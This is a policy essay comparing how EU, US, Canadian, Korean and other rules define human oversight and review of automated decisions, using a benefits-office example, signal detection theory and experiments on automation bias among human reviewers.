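"Reaction timeframe" in the European draft probably refers to how quickly a person must act to prevent harm, since the heading is in the risk management section. This is different from how long a person needs to make a good decision. The benefits office might have eight hours before the letters go out and still give each claim only 76 seconds.

The Data Protection Supervisor addresses the second kind of time when it recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review". An official could cite this when asking for more staff, but a manager could reply that 76 seconds is sufficient. To settle the argument, they would need evidence of how many errors caseworkers catch at that speed.

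### Proof

To get such evidence, AESIA proposes that the provider build a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer would use it before launch and in training. In the aid example, the system suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official must notice the error, mark the amount as wrong and give the correct range.

The benefits office could plant 50 errors among 1,000 old claims and have its caseworkers review them at their normal speed. If they found only 20 of the errors, the office would have good reason to distrust its process. AESIA sets no pass mark or minimum number of planted errors, but both matter. With an 80% pass mark and ten planted errors, a caseworker who catches only half of all errors would still pass about once in every 18 tests. With 50 planted errors, the same caseworker would almost never pass.

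AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real one. This protects applicants, but caseworkers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the test could make the review look better than it is. Langer and colleagues also note that it is unclear how often organisations should reassess their oversight. A test before launch would not detect that caseworkers had stopped opening files two years after it.

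AESIA wants the system to log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. The office could then see how often each caseworker departs from the score and investigate if that rate suddenly falls. The log would not show whether a caseworker who agreed with the score had read the file.

The European logging draft instead defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the *system* functioned, so that an authority or the provider can check that it stayed within its intended purpose. Only the part on biometric identification has a heading for the people involved in review. One rule may still help a refused applicant. Where harm would be irreversible, providers must plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than the Act's minimum of six months.

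The Commission's checklist also requires tests in a standard to be reproducible and to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A test with planted errors could meet this requirement if the standard fixed the number of errors, the time per claim and the pass mark. If it left these to the provider, two providers could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

### Who should make these choices

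Critics object to letting private standards organisations make choices such as setting a pass mark for caseworkers, which would affect how many people wrongly lose a benefit. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know who writes them. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings published.

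The rules of CEN and CENELEC limit what outsiders can learn about how standards are drafted. Working documents should stay within the participating organisations, and experts promise not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) refers readers who want details of a particular standard to their national standards body. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith writes that getting a clear picture of the work used to require access to meetings or piecing together minutes and draft programmes. Smith, who chairs a standards consortium, also calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen.

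The complainant said that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, in a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both claims can be true, because a company that pays several people to draft full time may have more influence than a larger number of occasional participants. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because the Commission holds no official statistics on participation and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

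The price of the drafts is another obstacle. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, but says that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. On that view, people have a right to see the text only after they can no longer influence it through the enquiry. However, BSI's consultation page offers an option to read the draft and comment on it, and shows four comments.

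In October 2025 the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure to have key standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that a small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. If the enquiry's outcome is positive, the organisations can skip the formal vote and address any comments in the next version. A weak clause on overload, for example, could therefore appear in the first published version even if the committee agreed with an objection to it. CEN and CENELEC describe the measure as exceptional and temporary.

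The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the complaint on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to push for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. The press release two days later emphasises this request in its headline (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The outcome supports the critics' concerns about openness but not their claim that the Commission had failed in its duties.

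Legislation sets the essential requirements, and standards supply the technical detail. The Commission defends this division of labour as the way EU product law has worked since 1985. It adds that writing standards requires industry expertise, that anyone can comment during the enquiry, and that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not draft or vote.

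This is a good argument for leaving the design of an override button, or the number of planted errors in a test, to a standard. These details depend on the technology and would quickly become outdated in a statute. It is a weaker argument for letting a committee decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, because engineers have no special expertise in that question. The argument doesn't apply to caseloads, because the Commission's checklist discourages standards that regulate a deployer's resources. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 26 could address caseloads, but only as advice.

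The Act also allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" if the finished standards are inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the standards failed its review.

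## Laws that reserve a decision or a review to a person

The AI Act mostly lets the benefits office choose whether a caseworker or the model decides a claim. Some other laws reserve a decision to a person, so software may prepare it but not make it. Others allow software to decide but give anyone who loses out the right to have a person review the result.

Reserved decisions and rights of review apply to individual claims, while general oversight is a duty about the system as a whole. An inspector checking the office's oversight would look at the caseworkers' training records and test the override function. To check a reserved decision, the inspector would pull a refused claim and find out who refused it. To check a right of review, the inspector would pull a complaint and find out who answered it and whether that person could have changed the outcome.

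### Decisions that only a person may take

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing firms. Article 10(5) requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. The rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees.

Article 10(5) doesn't specify what the person must know, read or consider. Article 10(2) requires the staff who oversee the platform's systems and evaluate their effects to have competence, training and authority, but a platform that gave account decisions to other staff could argue that these requirements don't apply to them. A court might well reject this argument, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's account of its reviews, but the drafters could have prevented it by adding a sentence.

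Article 10(2) protects overseers' working conditions more strongly than the AI Act does. Platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight, and they may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise overseers for doing their job. If the benefits office had to follow this rule, a manager could not legally punish a caseworker for overriding 100 scores in a week. But the directive sets no caseload limit, so the office could argue that three caseworkers are sufficient.

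Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Where a state has missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine whether the treatment is necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

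Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more human involvement for systems with greater impact. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels, from level I, where the effects are minor, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Systems at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

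The difference between levels II and III would matter a lot to a Canadian version of the benefits office. If the office described a wrongful refusal as a short-term harm that an appeal can reverse, it might stay at level II and automate its refusals. If it counted the harm to someone who can't pay the rent during the appeal, it might reach level III. The department completes the questionnaire itself, although it has to publish the results.

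The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop when a weapon fires, although people often cite it as if it did. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets conditions for approving such weapons instead of banning them. A commander could therefore exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, without anyone confirming the individual strike. In Baum and Laux's terms, the commander would be an anticipatory overseer and not a gate.

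The directive is more specific about equipment and approval. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for turning the system on and off. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so two commanders could reach different conclusions about the same weapon and both comply.

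### Three hundred denials an hour

If an insurer's software proposes denials and a physician signs 300 an hour, the physician has 12 seconds for each, too little time to open a medical history, let alone consider it.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. California, like many other states, already required a qualified professional to make medical denials, but this requirement evidently did not ensure that doctors read the files.

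Even when the physician spends only 12 seconds on each case, the requirement has some effect. The physician can refuse to sign and could lose their licence. The review also adds a small cost per case. If an hour of the physician's time costs the insurer $150, each denial costs 50 cents to review at 300 an hour. At ten minutes per case, each would cost $25, and the insurer would have some reason to send only the denials it expects to be upheld.

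In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that laws require human oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it. On this view, a regulator who requires a task that nobody can do reliably is in effect requiring a breach of duty. Htin's example is software that finds tumours from patterns in a scan that humans cannot see, so a doctor could not verify the result by examining the scan.

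This objection is strong against the 12-second signature but weaker against Senate Bill 1120 itself. A physician deciding on medical necessity does not have to verify the software's reasoning, because the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history are separate evidence. With enough time, the physician could reach a decision without seeing the software's proposal.

The list of evidence also helps investigators. Time stamps showing 300 denials an hour would suggest that the physician had not reviewed and considered the history, so the state could pursue the insurer without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong. A driver whose account was closed in 12 seconds would have a harder case under the Platform Work Directive, because a person did technically make the decision.

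Reserving a decision to a physician helps if the law also describes the physician's work and somebody checks the records, but otherwise it mainly changes whose name is on the denial.

### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, so nobody in Colorado can use the new right as of December 2026.

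The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets people request "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision that automated technology materially influenced. It covers areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also meet four conditions:

- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
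- The reviewer has training in conducting the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the system's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, its categories of inputs and the main factors behind it.

The third condition is unusual because it makes resisting automation bias part of Colorado's definition. Article 14 of the AI Act, by comparison, requires a system to enable overseers to remain aware of that bias. A caseworker who had read the warnings about automation bias but confirmed the score without thinking would not meet Colorado's condition.

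Colorado also removes much of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the act covers technology that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, while California's rules on automated decisions apply only where a business decides without human involvement. If a caseworker in Colorado signs a refusal that the score influenced, the applicant can still request a review. The Platform Work Directive's rights of explanation and review likewise cover decisions that an automated system took or supported.

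This makes it important to determine when a score has influenced a decision. The state's draft rules presume influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A caseworker who read the whole file, saw the score and independently agreed with it would trigger the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this test confuses correlation with causation and discourages human review.

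The first half of that complaint is fair, but the office could rebut the presumption by showing that the caseworker had independently reviewed substantial information. This mostly requires keeping notes, which an office should be able to produce if its caseworkers really read the files.

The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could limit it considerably. An August 2026 draft from the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) tried to constrain this exception by putting the burden of proof on the deployer and listing factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, whether the decision is reversible, and the cost of the review. The draft presumed that review was reasonable where the decision severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need.

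The August draft also proposed some rules for reviews. Whenever feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Management could not steer the reviewer, and automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. The deployer had to answer within 45 days and keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the time stamps, the available evidence and the written reasons.

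One of the draft's examples requires less of the reviewer. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's definition, which requires the reviewer to consider available primary evidence. Under the same approach, a benefits office could answer a complaint about a missing employer's letter by confirming that the model had worked as designed. Another of the draft's examples suggests that this would not be enough. In that example, the software lacked important information, so the reviewer had to consider a tenant's new evidence.

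The draft also treated a full reversal as an indication that a review was meaningful. This is weak evidence, because it would favor a reviewer who reversed every refusal over one who carefully confirmed ten correct refusals.

SIFMA (2026), which represents the American securities industry, wanted a meaningful review to be defined by the reviewer's competence and authority rather than by organisational separation. There is a good case for requiring both competence and separation, because an independent reviewer who can't understand a benefits file is no use, and a competent reviewer may be reluctant to overturn their own manager's decision.

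The statute requires a human reviewer to be trained, have the authority to override, consider evidence, understand the output and not default to it. The attorney general's office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw still considered the draft's review rule too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only training and the authority to override. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt final rules.

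Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, so people cannot sue under the act, and a company usually has 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the state's law department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

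The act also has large gaps in coverage. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms, and it exempts most organisations covered by federal health privacy law, except in employment matters. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment therefore generally has no right to review under this act, whereas California reserves that decision to a physician. It is unclear whether the act applies to a public benefits office, because it covers public benefits but defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado". A company that decides claims for the state fits that definition, but a public office could argue that it does not.

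If a company refuses a claim on 1 January 2027, the statute gives it 30 days to explain the role of the technology and the right to review. If the applicant requests a review on 31 January and the 45-day limit from the August draft applies, the answer could come as late as 17 March. The draft required the company to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime "where possible". Suspension would help someone whose existing benefit the company wants to stop, because payments could continue, but suspending a refusal does not start payments to a new applicant.

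### Review under the Platform Work Directive

Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a platform that closes a worker's account to give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The platform must also provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.

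Article 11 is headed "Human review", but the paragraph that creates the right does not state that a person must carry out the review. The article's requirements of competence, training and authority apply to the contact person. A court would probably read the paragraph in light of the heading, and a human must make decisions about accounts anyway. The omission matters more for decisions that the directive allows an automated system to make, such as refusing to pay for a completed delivery.

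The deadline for correcting a decision can also pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it. A driver who loses an account on 1 March and requests a review on 10 March may not get a reply until 24 March, nine days after the correction deadline. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation.

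Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these articles and can impose fines up to the maximum for the most serious GDPR breaches. A platform that ignores a request therefore risks a much larger fine than a company in Colorado does.

### Duties stated in general terms

Three further texts require human oversight or review without describing the human's work in much detail.

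South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for some decisions on loans and public services, must have people manage and supervise it. The article does not specify what the supervisors must know or be able to change. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

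American federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. For AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety, an agency must ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, and train the people who operate the system. Where appropriate, it must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system unless it gets a waiver. A later administration can rewrite the memorandum, which replaced a 2024 version.

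The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure adequate oversight suited to the context and risks, and effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. The convention's explanatory report mentions human review as one possible safeguard. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it binds only its parties. It sets no staffing rules for a benefits office, but an applicant's lawyer might use it to argue that a state had to provide some way to challenge an automated refusal.

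### A sector rule for medicines factories

Rules for a single industry can be far more specific. Draft Annex 22 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, for example, covers AI in the production of medicines. A 2025 consultation by the European Commission and an international body of medicines inspectors drew about 1,300 comments on it. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, though the European Medicines Agency had expected a final version by the end of the year.

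The draft covers uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it accepts only models that no longer change and always give the same output for the same input. It advises against using generative AI for them, so a manufacturer cannot make a chatbot acceptable in a critical task by having someone check its answers.

The draft lets a manufacturer do less testing of a permitted model if it uses human review. If an operator makes a decision with input from a less-tested model, the manufacturer must include the operator's responsibility in its description of the model's intended use. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task, and keep records. Depending on the risk, it may have to check every output.

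Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the column, considers this the harder part, because most companies know much more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently. Similarly, the benefits office could tell an inspector how often the model is wrong, but probably not how often each caseworker notices its errors.

Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If caseworkers got 4% of claims wrong, a model that gets 5% wrong would fail. The office could apply this test only if it had measured its caseworkers' error rate before it bought the model.

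The draft also suggests that a model could mark results as "undecided" when its confidence is low. If the benefits model passed the 100 claims with its lowest confidence scores to the caseworkers, they would have over 12 minutes for each. This would work well if most of the 50 errors were among those 100 claims, but the caseworkers would not see any errors the model made with high confidence.

Bhandari describes a case of confident error in which a manufacturer used a model to classify the risk of production problems, and its quality team approved each classification. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, then used at a packaging site. It rated problems as low or medium risk when the reports lacked words it recognised, such as "sterile". Some of these problems should have been rated high, but each classification looked reasonable by itself. The error became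 visible only when someone compared several months of results by site.

This is one consultant's account of one client, but it shows how a team can review every output and still miss a serious fault. The manufacturer responded by requiring a formal assessment before using the tool at any site it had not been trained on. A benefits office could require a similar assessment before extending its model to a new district.

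### The texts compared

A dash in the table means the text sets no specific requirement. The first column gives each text's status in December 2026 where timing matters.

| Text | Human's position | Competence | Information | Power | Time or workload | Proof of effectiveness | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involved in the decision, or reviews it on request | — | — | — | — | — | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
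| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Involved in the decision, or reviews it on request | — | — | — | — | — | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (mostly from December 2027) | Oversees the system | Competence and training | Limits of the system; how to interpret its output | Override, reverse or stop | "Necessary support" | — | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Platform Work Directive (national laws due 2 December 2026) | Decides on accounts; oversees systems | For overseers and contact persons | — | Overseers can override | "Sufficient human resources"; reply in two weeks | Evaluation of effects every two years | Up to the highest GDPR fines |
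| California Senate Bill 1120 | Decides medical necessity | Licence and clinical competence | Provider's recommendation, history and circumstances | Makes the decision | No minimum per case | Periodic review of the tool | State penalties |
| Canada's directive | Makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Training on the system | — | Makes the final decision | — | Monitoring of the system's results | Internal measures |
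| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercises judgement over force | Trained operators | Understandable interface | Activate and deactivate | — | Realistic testing of the weapon | Refusal of approval |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from January 2027) | Reviews on request | Training | Primary evidence; limits and main factors of the output | Approve, modify or override | 45 days to reply in the August draft rules | Records in the August draft rules | Up to $20,000 per violation |
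| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Manages and supervises | — | — | — | — | — | Up to 30 million won |
| US federal memorandum | Oversees; reviews on request where appropriate | Training | — | Intervene | "Timely" review | Testing of the system | Agency must stop using it |
| Council of Europe convention | Left to each state | — | — | — | — | — | None for organisations |
| Draft Annex 22 | Decides with the model's input | Training | — | Approves test criteria and results | May have to check every output | Monitoring of the operator's consistency | Through factory inspections |

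Only the information column is mostly empty, with dashes for eight of the twelve texts. The columns for time or workload and for proof of effectiveness are about half empty, and their entries are weaker than they appear. A deadline of two weeks or 45 days limits how long a person waits for an answer, but it does not give the reviewer a minimum time to think, and it could make an understaffed office hurry. None of the texts limits the number of cases per reviewer.

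Most of the entries under proof concern the system rather than the human. California requires insurers to review how their tools perform, and the US Defense Department tests its weapons. The Platform Work Directive comes closer to assessing the human because it requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual decisions on workers, with the workers' representatives involved. Only draft Annex 22 requires an organisation to monitor how well the person does the job.

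Competence and power are easier to regulate because an organisation can document them with a training certificate and a job description. The physician who signs 300 denials an hour has both competence and power. The main evidence against that physician would be the unread medical history, which counts in California because the statute requires someone to consider it.

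## Whether human reviewers correct the errors of AI systems

A reviewer with the authority to override a system can make its results worse by changing outputs that were right. The benefits office's model produces 950 right outputs a day and 50 wrong ones, so the caseworkers have many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is an error in the system's output. Two rates describe the overseer's performance:

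- **Hit rate (H):** the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overturns.
- **False-alarm rate (F):** the share of right outputs that the overseer overturns.

Suppose the benefits model answers only yes or no, so overturning a wrong answer always makes it right. A caseworker overturns 60% of the 50 wrong answers and 10% of the 950 right ones. This corrects 30 errors but introduces 95 new ones by overturning correct answers. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115, and accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%.

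Each day, review at this office fixes 50 × H answers and spoils 950 × F, where H is the share of wrong answers that caseworkers correct and F is the share of correct answers they overturn. Review improves accuracy only if 50H is greater than 950F, which means that F must be below H/19. If caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, review therefore improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the correct answers, or 30 a day.

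If a share *p* of the model's answers is wrong, review improves accuracy only if F is below H × *p*/(1 − *p*). If the provider cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, the same caseworker could overturn only about 0.6% of the correct answers without making accuracy worse. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as models improve.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but an office may consider some worse than others. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrong override, this caseworker's review reduces total harm when 30*k* is greater than 95, so *k* must be above about 3.2. A wrongful refusal can leave a family without income, but a caseworker who overrides a correct approval also causes a wrongful refusal, so the office can't assume that wrong overrides do little harm. It could reduce this problem by letting caseworkers overturn only refusals.

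Langer and colleagues distinguish an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can detect errors, from their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is response bias, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution. For the caseworker above, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c about 0.51. Someone with a d′ of zero can't tell wrong answers from right ones. A positive c means the person is biased towards leaving the model's answer unchanged.

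A manager can shift a caseworker's response bias by telling them to override less, but this does not improve their sensitivity. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a caseworker with a d′ of 1.53 would achieve the highest accuracy by overturning only about 12% of the wrong answers and 0.4% of the right ones. That would fix about six errors a day and add about three, raising accuracy from 95% to 95.3%. To gain much more, the office would have to make errors easier to recognise.

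Langer and colleagues also apply the method to unfair outputs. The tester must first choose a standard of fairness, because a reviewer who applies a different one will appear to miss errors and raise false alarms.

### How often people adopt a machine's mistake

Reviewers who trust an AI system's output too much, a tendency called automation bias, correct fewer of its errors. Estimates of how common this is vary across recent experiments, partly because it is counted in different ways.

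In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI model. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with the model, 477 (9.1%) were right where the unaided diagnosis had been wrong. Accuracy fell in 32 (0.6%), including 12 in which the pathologist adopted the model's error. This is a very good result for AI as an adviser, with about 15 corrections for every loss of accuracy. The trial is weaker evidence about pathologists as overseers, because most of the gain came from the model correcting the pathologist.

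*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, had a worse result. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI estimate changed their judgement of whether the share was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Under time pressure, the rate of harmful changes stayed at about 7%, but the resulting estimates were less accurate. The sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions, so it would be risky to infer that hurrying a caseworker doesn't increase automation bias.

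*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. The cadets' training or experience may have made them more resistant to bad advice, but it did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The experiment could not measure whether people noticed problems that the system failed to mention, as a caseworker must when a model approves a false claim without any warning.

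Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

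Every doctor in the trial had access to the chatbot, so part of this gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided performance. Correct advice improved accuracy a great deal, but incorrect advice lowered it well below what the professionals achieved alone. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in a wrong recommendation.

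The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If the benefits office's software lets reviewers accept a score with one click but requires them to fill in a form to override it, the office's hit rate will probably fall.

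The largest effects come from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and few hospitals would buy one with a 30% error rate.

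Still, the difference between a 7% rate and a fall of 60 percentage points is smaller than it looks. The 7% is the share of all assessments in the tumour-cell experiment that were changed harmfully, while the mammogram figures cover only cases where the advice was wrong. If the caseworkers accept 40 of the model's 50 errors, those 40 are 4% of all 1,000 claims but 80% of the errors. An office needs the second figure to know whether its review works.

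### Overrides in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would perform well or pay back the most.

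They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Participants' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

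Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic model's bias from affecting the outcome. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

These professionals often rejected the model's advice, though. Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either model. They did not distinguish the advice that deserved rejection from the rest, a problem that signal detection theory calls low sensitivity.

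Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair model partly to suit their discriminatory preferences. Their data also show that these preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it, so the fair model did not worsen the overseers' bias. Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for doing a job, and nobody in the experiment faced a discrimination claim. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals gave some reasons to expect similar behaviour at work. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

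Experiments with civil servants are somewhat more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three Dutch studies, the last with 1,345 civil servants. None found that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the earlier studies, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, but the civil servants in the last study did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm contributed to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. If so, the effect may fade over time.

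### Whether the pair beats the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments produced 370 comparisons in total. The paper reports differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*.

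On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was classifying images of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

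On these results, caseworkers with a model would probably decide claims more accurately than caseworkers working by hand, but less accurately than a model that is right 95% of the time, unless they could beat 95% by themselves. For a law that adds a person to an automated process, the relevant comparison is with the model alone.

A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* supports the same conclusion. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Today's models are much stronger, so AI probably outperforms people more often now than in any of these experiments.

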